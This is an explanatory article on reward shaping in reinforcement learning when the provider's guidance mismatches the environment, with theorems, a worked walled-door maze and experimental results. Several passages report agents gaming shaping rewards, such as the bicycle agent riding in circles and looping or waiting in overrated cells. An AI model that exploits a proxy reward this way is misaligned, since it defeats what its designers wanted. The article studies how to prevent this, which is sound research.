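# Reward shaping when the guidance does not match the environment

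## What guidance is and how it can be wrong

Reward shaping is a technique in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error. It adds extra rewards during training that encode someone's knowledge of how to do the task, so the program does not have to discover everything by itself. That knowledge may be wrong for the program's environment. For example, there may be a wall where the person remembers a door, or the steps of a plan may be in an order that nobody could carry out. The extra rewards then encourage the program to attempt things that are useless or impossible.

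### Learning from reward

The program is the *agent*, and whatever it acts on is its *environment*. At each step the agent observes a *state* s (its position in a maze, say, and whether it holds a key), picks an *action* a, and receives a number, the *reward*, along with the next state s′. *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reduces any such problem to three signals: actions, states and rewards. The agent's rule for picking actions is its *policy*. The *dynamics* of the environment are the probabilities that action a leads from s to s′. The agent does not know them at the start and can rely only on its own experience. The standard textbook is Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018).

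The agent tries to maximise the *discounted return*,

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where r₀ is the reward for the first step, r₁ the reward for the second, and so on. The discount factor γ usually lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts in full on the first step, as 0.9 on the second and as 0.81 on the third, so the shorter of two routes to the same reward is worth more.

Many algorithms work by estimating *Q-values*. Q(s, a) is the return that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. An agent that knew the Q-values of the best policy would need nothing else, since it could always take the action with the highest one. Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, a survey, give the update rule of Q-learning, the simplest algorithm of this family:

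Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

After each step, the algorithm moves its old estimate a fraction α (the learning rate) of the way towards the reward just received plus the discounted best estimate from the next state. The agent also has to *explore*, because it cannot learn the value of an action that it never tries. Agents commonly take a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise take the action that looks best.

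The update rule also shows why some tasks are so hard. Suppose that every estimate starts at 0 and that the only reward is a 1 at the goal. Until the agent first reaches the goal, the bracket is 0 at every step and no estimate changes. The first success raises only the estimate for the last step, and later visits carry that value backwards one step at a time. Rewards of this kind are called *sparse*. *Using Incomplete and Incorrect Plans to Shape Reinforcement Learning* (Müller, Berg and Kudenko, 2023) gives the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* as the notorious example, where the player must climb three ladders and a rope and dodge an enemy before the first key yields any reward. In the paper's experiments, plain Q-learning reliably solved a household task with keys, locked doors and a charging station in only 40% of runs after 500,000 steps. In a crafting game modelled on Minecraft, it never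 reached the goal in any evaluation.

### Guidance, and the beliefs behind it

People add guidance to make up for this missing feedback. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) lists other defects a task's reward can have: it can arrive long after the actions that earned it, score a whole attempt without identifying the good actions, or only approximate what people want. Reward shaping keeps this *task reward* R and adds a *shaping reward* F. The agent trains on R + F, but its performance is still measured by R alone.

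Guidance can cause trouble even without any false belief, because what the agent trains on differs from what people judge it on. In the best-known case, which Bahrpeyma recounts, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for making progress on a simulated bicycle, and it learned to ride in circles, which earned shaping reward without ever reaching the goal.

A common way to write guidance as a reward is to define a *potential* Φ(s), a number that measures how promising state s is. The shaping reward for a step from s to s′ is then γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), roughly the gain in promise. Under standard conditions, adding a reward of this form leaves the set of best policies unchanged, whatever the potential.

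Reward is one of four points at which Najar and Chetouani say advice can enter learning, along with the value estimates, the policy, and the choice of the next action. In *The Mechanism Matters*, Syed (2026) tries several ways of telling an agent that keys open doors. The agent is in a gridworld (a maze of square cells) and has to fetch a key to open the locked door that blocks its way to the goal. The fact can be given as an extra input that the agent observes, a shaping reward for getting the key and opening the door, or an *action mask*, a rule that forbids certain actions in certain states. The knowledge is the same in each case, but an agent can learn to overcome a misleading reward and can never try an action that a mask forbids.

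The *guidance provider* is the source of the knowledge, often a person but sometimes a planning program or a large neural network. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), for instance, a person types a short description of the goal and a model trained on images and text supplies the rest. The *provider's model* is the provider's representation of the environment's layout, its dynamics and what the agent can do there. A *mismatch* is any difference between that model and the true environment that makes the guidance wrong or incomplete.

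*Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) defines the human's version of the domain separately from the robot's. The two versions share a set of states and a starting state, but each has its own actions, transition probabilities and discount factor. The shared states are assumed for convenience, and the formalism also works when the human's states are a coarser summary of the robot's, as they normally are when people give advice about a machine.

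In their smallest example, one switch leads to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one. A supervisor who wants the safe state but has the switches confused will write a reward that sends the agent to the unsafe one. The supervisor has the right goal and the agent optimises the reward correctly, so the only error is the supervisor's belief about what the switches do.

### Seven kinds of mismatch

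Some errors are visible in the guidance itself, especially when it is a plan (a list of steps such as "get a key" and "open the door"). Müller and colleagues test their agents on several of these errors.

The plan for the Mario task has a *missing step*. The agent must open a door on the upper level with two keys from the lower level, but one key is hidden in a box. The expert does not know about that key, so the plan mentions only the visible one. Such omissions are fairly benign because the plan helps less than it could but gives the agent nothing to unlearn.

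A *step that the agent cannot achieve* is worse, since an agent that keeps trying to complete it never moves on. *Leveraging Approximate Symbolic Models for Reinforcement Learning via Skill Diversity* (Guan, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2022) gives the example of a user who expects a door to stay ajar after a household robot has gone through it. The door closes by itself, so the robot can never reach the state that the user describes as success, with the robot in the room and the door open. Müller and colleagues group needless steps with unachievable ones because the agent has to learn to skip both.

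A plan with the *wrong order* may be impossible to follow even if each step is correct. The expert in the Minecraft-like task wants the agent to collect four pieces of wood, then craft three planks, then two sticks. But the agent can carry only one item of each kind, so it has to turn its first piece of wood into something else before it can pick up a second.

An *ambiguous step* covers both useful and useless states. The plan for Guan and colleagues' robot calls for a key, but only one of the several keys in the house fits. A robot that learns the quickest way to satisfy the step takes the nearest key, which is the wrong one. An expert who cannot tell the keys apart may also deliberately specify "any key" and leave the agent to try them.

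Other mismatches come from mistaken beliefs behind the guidance. *Wrong dynamics* means that the provider misjudges what follows from an action. The Mario plan sends the agent down a ladder and back up it, but the ladder breaks after one use, so an agent that follows the plan gets stuck on the lower level. Wrong dynamics can also spoil demonstrations. In the gridworld experiments of *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018), simulated users acted on scrambled beliefs about what each action did. The usual method for inferring a person's goals from their behaviour then learned the wrong rewards, because it treated the users' mistakes as preferences. When the researchers estimated the scrambled beliefs and accounted for them, the inferred rewards were accurate.

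*Wrong beliefs about what the agent can do* concern the machine rather than its surroundings. The user of the household robot is not a roboticist and does not know that this model has a small battery and must recharge on the way. The user's description leaves out the charging dock and the battery level, so the plan is missing a step. Similarly, a user who does not know about the one-item inventory puts steps in the wrong order. This kind of false belief can therefore cause different errors in the guidance, and fixing one line of a plan may not correct the belief behind it.

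A provider can know the environment perfectly and still specify the wrong goal, for example by rewarding a means as if it were an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that even a slight confusion of the two can produce severe misalignment. The environments at risk have high-reward states that the agent cannot visit often, and also states that lead to good things and are easy to revisit but give well below average reward themselves. A charging dock on the way to a rare prize would be an example of the second kind of state.

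Bad weighting can have a similar effect. *Trajectory First* (2025) deliberately set the collision penalty far too high in a button-pressing robot task. Agents trained with a standard method learned to avoid touching the object at all, and their final returns were near zero.

### What a mismatch can damage

*Final performance* is the task reward the agent earns after training. *Learning speed* is how much experience it needs to get there. Syed reports both for the key-and-door gridworld, with correct guidance and 30 runs per method. The agent solved the task in 21 runs without guidance, 29 with shaping rewards and 26 with an action mask. Learning speed, measured as the area under the learning curve, was 0.39 without guidance, 0.65 with shaping and 0.69 with the mask. The mask therefore did better than shaping on speed but worse on final performance. Both differences are too small to be strong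 evidence, but they show why a report needs both measures.

The distinction matters more when the guidance is wrong. Shaping that provably preserves the best policy protects final performance only if training lasts long enough, and it does not guarantee fast learning. In practice, training has a limited budget, and an agent that is still unlearning the wrong guidance when the budget runs out performs badly. *Recovery* here means reaching, within the budget, the performance the agent would have had without the wrong guidance.

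*Behaviour fidelity* is how closely the trained agent acts as the provider intended, whatever reward it earns. Mechergui and Sreedharan describe such intentions as limits on how often the agent visits certain states, for example never entering a particular room. Fidelity fails for the agent with the confused switches because of the reward it was given. The agent earns the highest possible return on that reward and ends up where the supervisor did not want it.

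Guidance can also fail because the agent ignores it. Müller and colleagues see it as an advantage of their shaping method that an agent can learn to skip planned steps that do not help it reach the goal. This is useful when the step is a pointless detour, but Guan and colleagues point out that advice may also express preferences and safety constraints. The agent cannot tell a precaution that earns no task reward from a pointless detour, so it may learn to skip both.

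### The walled-up door

A very small maze gives a numerical example of these effects. The agent starts in cell S. The provider believes that a door beside the neighbouring cell D leads to the goal, which gives a reward of 1. In the provider's model, the agent steps into D, then goes through the door and collects the reward on its second step. With γ = 0.9, this route has a discounted return of 0.9.

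In the true environment, a wall fills the doorway and D is a dead end. The only route from S to the goal is a six-step detour that does not pass through D, with reward 1 on its last step. The reward is discounted five times, so the detour's return is 0.9⁵ = 0.590, the highest possible from S. If the agent first steps into D and back, the reward comes on the eighth step and the return is only 0.9⁷ = 0.478. An agent that waits at the wall forever gets a return of 0.

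The provider's potentials are Φ(S) = 0.5 and Φ(D) = 2, with 0 at the goal. A state that ends the attempt needs potential 0 so that shaping doesn't change the best policy. The provider rates D four times as promising as S, which is reasonable for a provider who believes the door is useful.

In this maze, final performance is worse if the trained agent earns less than 0.590, and learning is slower if the agent spends its early training around D. Fidelity depends on why the provider cared about D. If D was only a way to the goal, an agent that takes the detour does everything the provider wanted. If the provider also wanted the agent to visit D, perhaps to check something there, then the policy worth 0.590 does not follow the guidance, and the best policy that does earns 0.112 less.

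## Choosing a shaping reward that cannot change the best policy

A badly built shaping reward can change which policy gets the most reward, so even an agent that learns perfectly does the wrong thing. The circling bicycle of Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) is an example. The bicycle moves toward the goal for half of each circle and away from it for the other half. If the shaping reward is positive when the bicycle moves closer but not negative when it moves away, every lap adds to the total, and enough laps can be worth more than reaching the goal.

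The walled-up door example gives the same result if the provider rewards every gain in potential and ignores every loss. Moving from S to D raises the potential from 0.5 to 2 and gives a reward of 1.5. Moving back carries no penalty, so the agent can collect 1.5 on every second step. With γ = 0.9, the discounted total is 1.5 / (1 − 0.81) = 7.89, while the detour gives a task reward of only 0.590.

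*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) tested a bonus of this kind on two 9 × 9 gridworlds. In one, a wall with a single gap separates the agent from the goal. In the other, the barrier is a strip of lava that ends the attempt if the agent steps into it. The agent sees only nearby cells and learns with PPO, a widely used deep-learning algorithm that adjusts the policy directly. The potential was the negative straight-line distance to the goal, scaled to −1 at the start. Going back and forth between two neighbouring cells takes six actions, counting turns. Repeating this forever earns a total bonus of up to about 2.0, while reaching the goal gives a reward of less than 1.

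None of the 20 runs with this bonus learned the task. Using the same distances in the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), with nothing else changed, raised the mean success rate over training from 0.00 to 0.90 on the wall task and from 0.00 to 0.45 on the lava task.

### A distance reward among walls

In *Ecological Reinforcement Learning*, Co-Reyes, Sanjeev and colleagues (2020) tried a different distance reward in a gridworld with walls. The agent had to fetch wood and metal and combine them into an axe, for a reward of 100. It could see the 5 × 5 cells around it and carry one object at a time. At each step it received a penalty of 0.01 times its distance to the next thing it needed, and it received a reward of 1 for picking that thing up. Other agents instead got a one-time reward for each object, or trained in an easier world where the objects lay close by at first. The researchers ran each method ten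 times. They trained some agents with regular resets to a starting position and others in one unbroken lifetime, then tested them all in the original environment.

In the maze-like grid, with or without resets, agents with the distance reward did worse than agents from the easier world. Without resets, the distance-rewarded agent also got trapped in the corners, while agents trained by the other methods covered the floor much more evenly.

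The walls may not fully explain why the agent got stuck in corners. In a salad-making task without these walls, an agent with no shaping and no resets got stuck in corners too. Resets also helped the distance-rewarded agent in the maze move around more.

The reward probably did not change the best policy, although Co-Reyes and colleagues blame it for altering the true objective. Ignoring walls, the next object on an 8 × 8 grid is at most 14 moves away, so the penalty is at most about 0.14 per step, compared with a reward of 100 for an axe. Making the axe was therefore still the best policy unless the discounting was severe. The agent probably failed to find this policy because the way round a wall often starts with steps that increase the straight-line distance, and the agent is penalized more for these than for standing still.

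The experiment also combines two possible faults, because the distance ignores walls and the reward is not a difference in potential. Khabibullaev and Dandekar make the same criticism of most earlier comparisons between straight-line and shortest-path distances. The theorem below deals only with the form of the reward.

### The theorem and its proof

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), prompted by failures like the bicycle, identified a form of shaping reward that cannot make such loops worthwhile. In Bahrpeyma's statement, their theorem covers tasks with a discount factor below 1. If the designer adds

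F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the task reward, the set of best policies stays exactly the same.

The proof adds up the shaping reward along a path s₀, s₁, s₂, … The agent discounts this reward like any other, so the total is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) that comes from the second. The γ²Φ(s₂) in the second cancels a term from the third, and so on. Sums that collapse like this are called *telescoping*. After n steps only the two ends remain:

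γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

If the potentials are bounded, γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to 0 as n grows, and the total discounted shaping reward approaches −Φ(s₀). This limit is the same for every path from s₀, so shaping changes every policy's expected return by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best.

*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) gives the corresponding result for Q-values. In each state s, shaping lowers the optimal Q-value of every action by the same amount, Φ(s), so the action with the highest value does not change.

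The proof does not require Φ to be accurate, and it uses no facts about the environment's layout or dynamics. Under the shaping reward, the agent gains a bonus when it enters a state and loses that bonus when it leaves. If the provider of Φ overrates a state, the agent gains too large a bonus on entering but also loses the excess on leaving.

A single step around a loop can still give a large shaping reward, but the theorem rules out a loop that makes a policy better than it was under the task reward. In the maze, going from S to D gives 0.9 × 2 − 0.5 = 1.3. Coming back gives 0.9 × 0.5 − 2 = −1.55, or −1.395 after discounting, so the round trip totals −0.095.

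### The walled-up door with shaping

An agent that enters D and stays there gets 1.3 for the first step and 0.9 × 2 − 2 = −0.2 for each step it waits. If it waits forever, the discounted penalties add up to 1.8, so its return is 1.3 − 1.8 = −0.5. The detour's return is 0.590 − 0.5 = 0.090, whatever potentials the provider gave to the cells along it. The gap between the two policies is 0.590, the same as without shaping.

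A much larger error does not change these totals. If Φ(D) is 200 instead of 2, the reward is 179.5 for entering D and −20 for each step of waiting. The total for waiting forever is still −0.5.

Early experience is very different, however. The detour remains the best policy, but an agent that has just earned 179.5 needs a great deal of training to learn that D is worthless.

### What the necessity half claims

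Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. Take any shaping reward that depends on the current state, the action and the next state, but is not a difference in potential. There is then some environment with some task reward in which adding it changes the best policies. (Multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant is a harmless exception.)

Shaping rewards that do not come from a potential can still be harmless in some environments. Suppose that a provider gives a bonus for going through a door that locks behind the agent. The agent can collect the bonus only once, so it may well do no damage. But if the provider is wrong about the lock, the agent can collect the bonus repeatedly by walking back and forth. The bonus's safety therefore depends on the provider being right about the dynamics. A potential does not require this, so it is the safer choice when the provider may be mistaken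 about the environment.

Other forms of shaping reward can also leave the best policy unchanged, under different assumptions. Bahrpeyma describes a method from *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) that uses the agent's own value estimates to correct novelty bonuses, so that the best actions for the task remain best. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, it kept the benefit of the novelty bonus where earlier potential-style corrections did not. Its guarantee assumes that training ends in a stable policy, and the quality of the corrections depends on the accuracy of the value estimates.

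### Where an episode ends

The proof above followed a path that never ends, but training usually consists of separate attempts, or *episodes*. If an episode ends after n steps, the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) is left over. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) explains that this matters because the agent's actions influence which state it ends in, and therefore the leftover reward. The standard remedy, proposed by Grześ (2017) and also described in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), is to set the potential to zero at the last step of every episode.

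Suppose training in the maze cuts each episode off after 10 steps and leaves Φ(D) at 2. If an agent is waiting at D when time runs out, no later step subtracts the potential it was credited for being there. It earns 0.9¹⁰ × 2 − 0.5 = 0.197, which is more than it would earn by taking the detour.

| Behaviour | Task reward only | Shaping, no cut-off | Shaping, cut-off at 10 steps, last potential kept |
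|---|---|---|---|
| Take the detour | 0.590 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| Enter D, return, take the detour | 0.478 | −0.022 | −0.022 |
| Wait at D | 0 | −0.500 | 0.197 |

Setting the last potential to zero raises the penalty on the final step from 0.2 to 2, and waiting at D is worth −0.5 again. Longer episodes also reduce the problem because discounting shrinks the leftover potential. In this example, the detour has a higher return than waiting if episodes last at least 12 steps. A larger error in the potential requires longer episodes. With Φ(D) = 200, waiting would have the higher return in any episode of up to 55 steps.

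Researchers disagree about what the potential should be when a time limit cuts off an episode. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, say that it must be zero there as well as at a true ending. Khabibullaev and Dandekar keep the normal potential at the cut-off. With their γ of 0.99 and 324 steps, the discounted potential left in the return is at most about 4% of the largest potential.

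The right potential for the last state before a time limit depends on how the learning algorithm handles the cut-off. If it treats the cut-off as the end and counts nothing afterwards, the potential has to be zero. Some algorithms instead add the estimated value of the last state to stand in for the rewards that would have followed. An accurate estimate learned from shaped rewards already includes −Φ(sₙ), which cancels the potential left over from summing the shaping rewards. Setting the potential to zero as well would subtract Φ(sₙ) twice.

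The zero rule has a drawback even where it is correct. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that, in a task with a reward only at the goal, the rule gives every episode that misses the goal the same return, whether or not it came close. The paper's method therefore keeps the final potentials, giving up the guarantee in exchange for stronger guidance.

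Negative potentials create another difficulty, because the potential rises to zero when an episode ends, and the agent is rewarded for that rise even if it has failed. In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's lava task, a step into the lava halfway to the goal gives about 0.5 in shaping reward, while the best step towards the goal gives about 0.12. Dying in the lava is never the best policy, since it brings the same total shaping reward as reaching the goal but no task reward. However, an agent early in training has not learned this. With the 7 × 7 view, 53% of episodes in the first 500,000 steps ended in lava under the straight-line potential, compared with 23% without shaping.

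Müller and Kudenko saw a related failure in a gridworld where every step gave a reward of −1. To offset this penalty, they lowered all potentials except those of final states by about 20. Ending an episode in any state could then give a large shaping reward, even if time had run out. In some runs, the agent kept returning to the state where an earlier episode had been cut off. With this setting, the agent in each run either learned very quickly or did not learn at all within the allotted training.

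### The same discount factor in both places

The terms cancel only if the shaping reward uses the same γ as the learning algorithm. If the shaping reward uses another value γ′, the agent receives an additional reward of (γ′ − γ)Φ(s′) on every step. When γ′ is larger than γ, this rewards the agent for staying in states with high potential.

A programmer can easily make this mistake by using the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s) as the shaping reward, which amounts to setting γ′ = 1. In the maze, the agent then receives 1.5 for entering D and no penalty for waiting there, so waiting forever earns 1.5. If all the cells on the detour have the same potential as S, the detour earns only 0.295.

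Smaller errors can also change the best policy. With the same potentials on the detour, waiting becomes the best policy once γ′ exceeds about 0.933. Someone could cause such an error by tuning the learner's discount factor after writing the shaping code, without changing the potentials.

### Potentials that change during training

A provider who discovers the wall will want to lower Φ(D). Suppose the potential drops to 0 just after the agent has entered D and received 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. If the program uses the new potential when the agent leaves, it subtracts nothing, and the agent keeps the 1.8, which is about three times the detour's value.

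Devlin and Kudenko (2012) showed how to avoid this. If Φₖ is the potential in force at step k, the shaping reward should be

γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s).

When the agent leaves a state, the program subtracts the potential it used for that state when the agent arrived. The terms cancel as before, and the total is −Φ₀(s₀), provided the potentials are bounded and, as usual, the potential is zero at the end of an episode. The provider can therefore correct a wrong potential during training without changing the best policy.

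Bahrpeyma adds that if the potential depends on the learner's own estimates, the guarantee applies to a larger process that includes the learner's internal state, and it does not automatically carry over to the original task. Separately, converting arbitrary advice into a changing potential can itself alter the best policy.

A fixed potential can also depend on the agent's history. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) computes the potential from all the states visited so far, so it can rise each time the agent reaches a subgoal. The differences between successive potentials still telescope. To track such a potential properly, the learner should include the relevant history in its state, such as which subgoals it has reached.

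### Potentials computed from partial observations

The original theorem assumes that the potential depends on the full state. But a robot may see only part of a room, and a program may calculate the potential from a camera image. Khabibullaev and Dandekar note that the potential terms cancel along every path regardless of what the agent can see. Their argument extends the guarantee to policies that act on a limited view, apart from any potential left over at the time limit.

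The same reasoning applies to a potential calculated from an observation, as long as arrival and departure use the same reading. Suppose the camera's first image of D produces a potential of 2 and a second, noisier image produces 0.5. If the program uses the first for arrival and the second for departure, the amount subtracted at departure does not cancel the full bonus from arrival. An agent that can repeatedly provoke such errors could accumulate extra reward. Storing the first reading and using it again at departure prevents this.

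A limited view can still make learning harder, because the learner has to estimate returns that include −Φ(s), and Φ may depend on a position the learner cannot see. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested whether shaping helped more with a 5 × 5 view than with a 7 × 7 view. They found no clear difference, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule one out.

### Several agents

When several agents learn together, the best policy for one depends on what the others do, so the guarantee applies to the set of *Nash equilibria*, combinations of policies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own policy. Devlin and Kudenko (2011) showed that potential-based shaping leaves this set unchanged.

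This guarantee is weaker than the single-agent theorem. For example, suppose two agents must meet at the same door to open it, and door A gives each of them 10 while door B gives each of them 1. Meeting at either door is an equilibrium. A provider who wrongly prefers B can draw both agents there, and neither then gains by going to A alone. The shaping creates no new equilibrium, but it may lead the agents to the worse of the two, and more training may not move them to the better one.

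### Replay buffers, normalisation and neural networks

The theorem covers the task but not the components that modern learning algorithms add. Many of these algorithms store past steps in a *replay buffer* and learn from them repeatedly. This causes no special difficulty when the potential is fixed, but if the potential changes, the stored shaping rewards go out of date.

Bahrpeyma compares several ways to handle a potential that changes during training. A program can store the potentials from the time of each step, which keeps them correctly paired but mixes rewards from different periods in the same training batch. It can instead recalculate both terms with the current potential, which is valid fixed-potential shaping until the next revision changes the learner's target again. If it recalculates only the arrival term, the potentials no longer cancel and the theorem no longer applies.

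The vision-language method in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* revises its potential during training and recalculates stored rewards. Bahrpeyma could not tell from the published description which terms the method recalculates, and so treats its claim of policy invariance as unverified.

Reward normalisation divides rewards by a running estimate of their scale. If that estimate changes between the agent entering a state and leaving it, the shaping term added on entry no longer exactly cancels the one subtracted on exit. For this reason, Khabibullaev and Dandekar describe one of their theoretical identities as only approximate in their set-up. Bahrpeyma suggests monitoring the task reward and the shaping reward separately, and perhaps normalising them separately.

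Clipping, which replaces every reward above 1 with 1 and every reward below −1 with −1, can do more damage. In the maze, the reward for entering D would be 1 instead of 1.3, and the reward for returning to S would be −1 instead of −1.55. One round trip would then yield a total discounted reward of 0.1, and repeating it forever would yield 0.526. If the detour cells have the same potential as S, the detour still yields 0.090, so clipping makes the loop the better policy.

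Neural networks also change how shaping affects learning. For Q-learning with a table, Wiewiora (2003) proved that shaping is equivalent to adding the potential Φ(s) to every initial Q-value in state s and then training on the task reward alone, provided that the agent chooses actions by comparing their values. A wrong potential therefore has the same effect as wrong initial Q-values. Bahrpeyma cautions against assuming the same equivalence for neural networks, where changing the estimate for one state can also change it for others.

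Even adding a constant to all non-final potentials can affect learning. Müller and Kudenko tested such shifts with DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning, using ten training runs per setting. In Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, performance stayed close to zero with shifts that added a positive amount to each step's reward. With zero or negative shifts, the agent learned faster and better than with no shaping. In Mountain Car, where a car must build up speed to climb a hill, the agent solved the task reliably in only two of the tested settings, one with no shift and one with a shift that offset the penalty of 1 per step.

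On the wall task with the smaller view, 3 of 10 runs with a shortest-path potential got stuck in loops and never learned, and Khabibullaev and Dandekar could not explain why. The potential's negative sign seemed a likely cause, because the undiscounted reward in these runs was higher for running out of time (2.51–2.77) than for reaching the goal (2.11–2.14). But a shift that reversed this effect still left 2 of 10 runs stuck, while every run without shaping learned.

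Their main comparison resembles the mismatch in the door example, because a straight-line potential describes an environment without barriers. On the lava task with the larger view, the mean success rate over training was 0.84 with the shortest-path potential, 0.56 without shaping and 0.45 with the straight-line potential. With ten runs each, the difference between the last two could easily be chance. Both potentials have the form the theorem requires, but three of the straight-line runs never learned the task in 3 million steps, while all ten shortest-path runs did.

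## Estimating how long recovery takes

Potential-based shaping rewards leave the best policy unchanged, but this guarantee doesn't limit how long an agent takes to find that policy. In a gridworld experiment in *RECREG* (2026), one learner with automatically generated potential-based rewards collapsed to the safest policy available, which earned no task reward. With a differently designed potential-based reward, the same learner became both safer and better at the task. For tabular Q-learning, a short calculation shows how long a wrong potential can delay an agent.

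### Shaping as a set of starting values

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two agents to prove that shaping is equivalent to raising the initial Q-values. The first agent starts with estimates Q₀(s, a) and receives the shaping reward. The second starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s) and receives no shaping reward. If both go through the same sequence of steps, every update changes both agents' estimates by the same amount.

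The proof compares the brackets in the two update rules. The first agent's bracket contains the shaping reward, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). The second agent receives no shaping reward, but its estimates are higher by Φ(s′) in s′ and by Φ(s) in s, so its bracket contains the same two terms. The tables therefore always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in s.

Most common rules for choosing actions only compare Q-values within a state, so this difference does not affect them. The result also requires a fixed potential, because Müller and Kudenko note that no simple change to the starting values reproduces a potential that varies during training. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions unrealistically strict, but they hold for the small maze with the walled-up door.

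### Unlearning the door

Suppose that Q₀ is 0 everywhere. The provider's potential of 2 for cell D then amounts to a starting Q-value of 2 for every action in D. To keep the arithmetic simple, let D have only one action, which bumps into the wall. It earns nothing and leaves the agent in D, so its true value is 0. Each try changes the estimate to

Q + α(0 + γQ − Q) = (1 − α(1 − γ))Q,

and after k tries the estimate is

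2(1 − α(1 − γ))ᵏ.

With a learning rate α of 0.1 and γ = 0.9, each try removes 1% of the estimate. The estimate takes 138 tries to fall to 0.5, the provider's rating of S. With γ = 0.99, each try removes only 0.1%, and the same fall takes 1,386 tries.

The estimate falls slowly because the action returns the agent to the overrated cell. In the first update at γ = 0.9, the agent compares an estimate of 2 with a discounted estimate of 1.8 and corrects only a tenth of the 0.2 difference. If the action led to a cell with an accurate estimate, each try would remove 10% of the error at any discount factor, and 14 tries would cut it to a quarter.

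A larger error takes longer to unlearn, but the number of tries grows more slowly than the error. If Φ(D) is 200, the fall to 0.5 takes 597 tries at γ = 0.9 and 5,989 at γ = 0.99. A potential a hundred times larger takes a little over four times as many tries to unlearn.

The learning rate can matter much more than the size of the error. Programmers often reduce it over time so that random variation in rewards averages out. The same calculation with three schedules, starting from Φ(D) = 2, gives very different results:

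| Learning rate on the k-th try | Tries at γ = 0.9 | Tries at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 throughout | 138 | 1,386 |
| 1/k | about 540,000 | about 10⁶⁰ |
| 1/(1 + (1 − γ)k) | 30 | 300 |

The 1/k schedule satisfies the usual conditions for Q-learning to converge, but convergence can still take too long for a real training run. *Q-learning with Uniformly Bounded Variance* (2020) finds that this problem is general. With this schedule, the expected squared error after n updates shrinks no faster than 1/n^(2(1 − γ)), and the exponent is only 0.02 at γ = 0.99. For the third schedule, *Stochastic approximation with cone-contractive operators* (2019) gives an upper bound on the number of updates. One term is proportional to the largest error in the starting values, divided by 1 − γ. Other terms depend on the spread of the true values and the noise, so they remain even if the guidance is perfect.

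A constant learning rate has the opposite weakness, because the estimates keep fluctuating if the environment is random. *Sharp asymptotic theory for Q-learning with LDTZ learning rate and its generalization* (2026) tested a compromise in a 4 × 4 gridworld with γ = 0.99, using a rate that starts high and falls linearly to zero at the end of training. Over 500 simulations, this schedule did about as well as a constant rate early on and also converged at the end. It should suit an agent with wrong guidance, since most of the unlearning happens while the rate is still high.

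The one-action calculation leaves out several things that happen in a real maze. If three actions in D bump into walls, the agent has to lower all three estimates, which takes three times as many tries. The overestimate also spreads to S, because stepping from S into D leads to a cell with an estimate of 2, and one try raises the estimate for that step from 0.5 to 0.63. However, an agent with a replay buffer can repeat the update from a single stored bump 138 times without hitting the wall again. The calculation counts updates, and the number of steps in the environment may be different.

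### Why underrating can be worse

An agent that overrates D visits it often and so collects evidence that D is worse than it estimated. If the provider underrates the detour, the agent may avoid it and never learn that it is better than the guidance suggests.

Suppose every estimate starts at −1 and the agent tries an action that achieves nothing. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the update raises that action's estimate to −0.99. This is higher than the estimates of the untried actions, so the agent repeats the action until a random choice makes it try something else. Wiewiora notes that Q-learning with starting values below the true ones may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to reach the goal even once. In an environment without randomness, starting values that are too high keep this time polynomial, which means it grows no faster than a fixed power of those numbers.

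The detour takes six steps. Suppose the agent has four possible moves in each cell and picks one at random 10% of the time. As long as its preferred move is wrong in all six cells, it has a 0.025 chance of making the right move in each, so the probability of completing the detour in six consecutive steps is 0.025⁶, or about one in four billion.

Golowich and Moitra (2021), in *Can Q-Learning be Improved with Advice?*, analysed this asymmetry for an agent that receives predicted Q-values before training. They measure performance by *regret*, the total reward the agent loses during learning compared with following the best policy from the start. Their main condition is that the prediction for the best action in each state is never below its true value. Predictions for other actions can be too high, but regret then depends on how many of those actions look at least as good as the best one. Without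 advice, the worst-case bound on regret grows with the square root of the number of state-action pairs. With advice that meets the condition, the bound counts only the misleading pairs, so it falls to about a tenth if they are 1% of the total.

The guarantee fails if the prediction for the best action is too low. In a one-state example, that prediction is far too low and all the others are accurate. An agent that trusts the predictions always takes the second-best action and loses the same amount on every step. Golowich and Moitra prevent this by reserving part of training for exploration that does not rely on the predictions. In the one-state case, reserving 1% of the steps gives a bound for arbitrary predictions about ten times as large as reserving nearly all the steps. The benefit of good predictions shrinks as the reserved share grows, so the provider has to decide in advance how much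 of that benefit to give up for protection against bad predictions.

### When the agent relies on the heuristic

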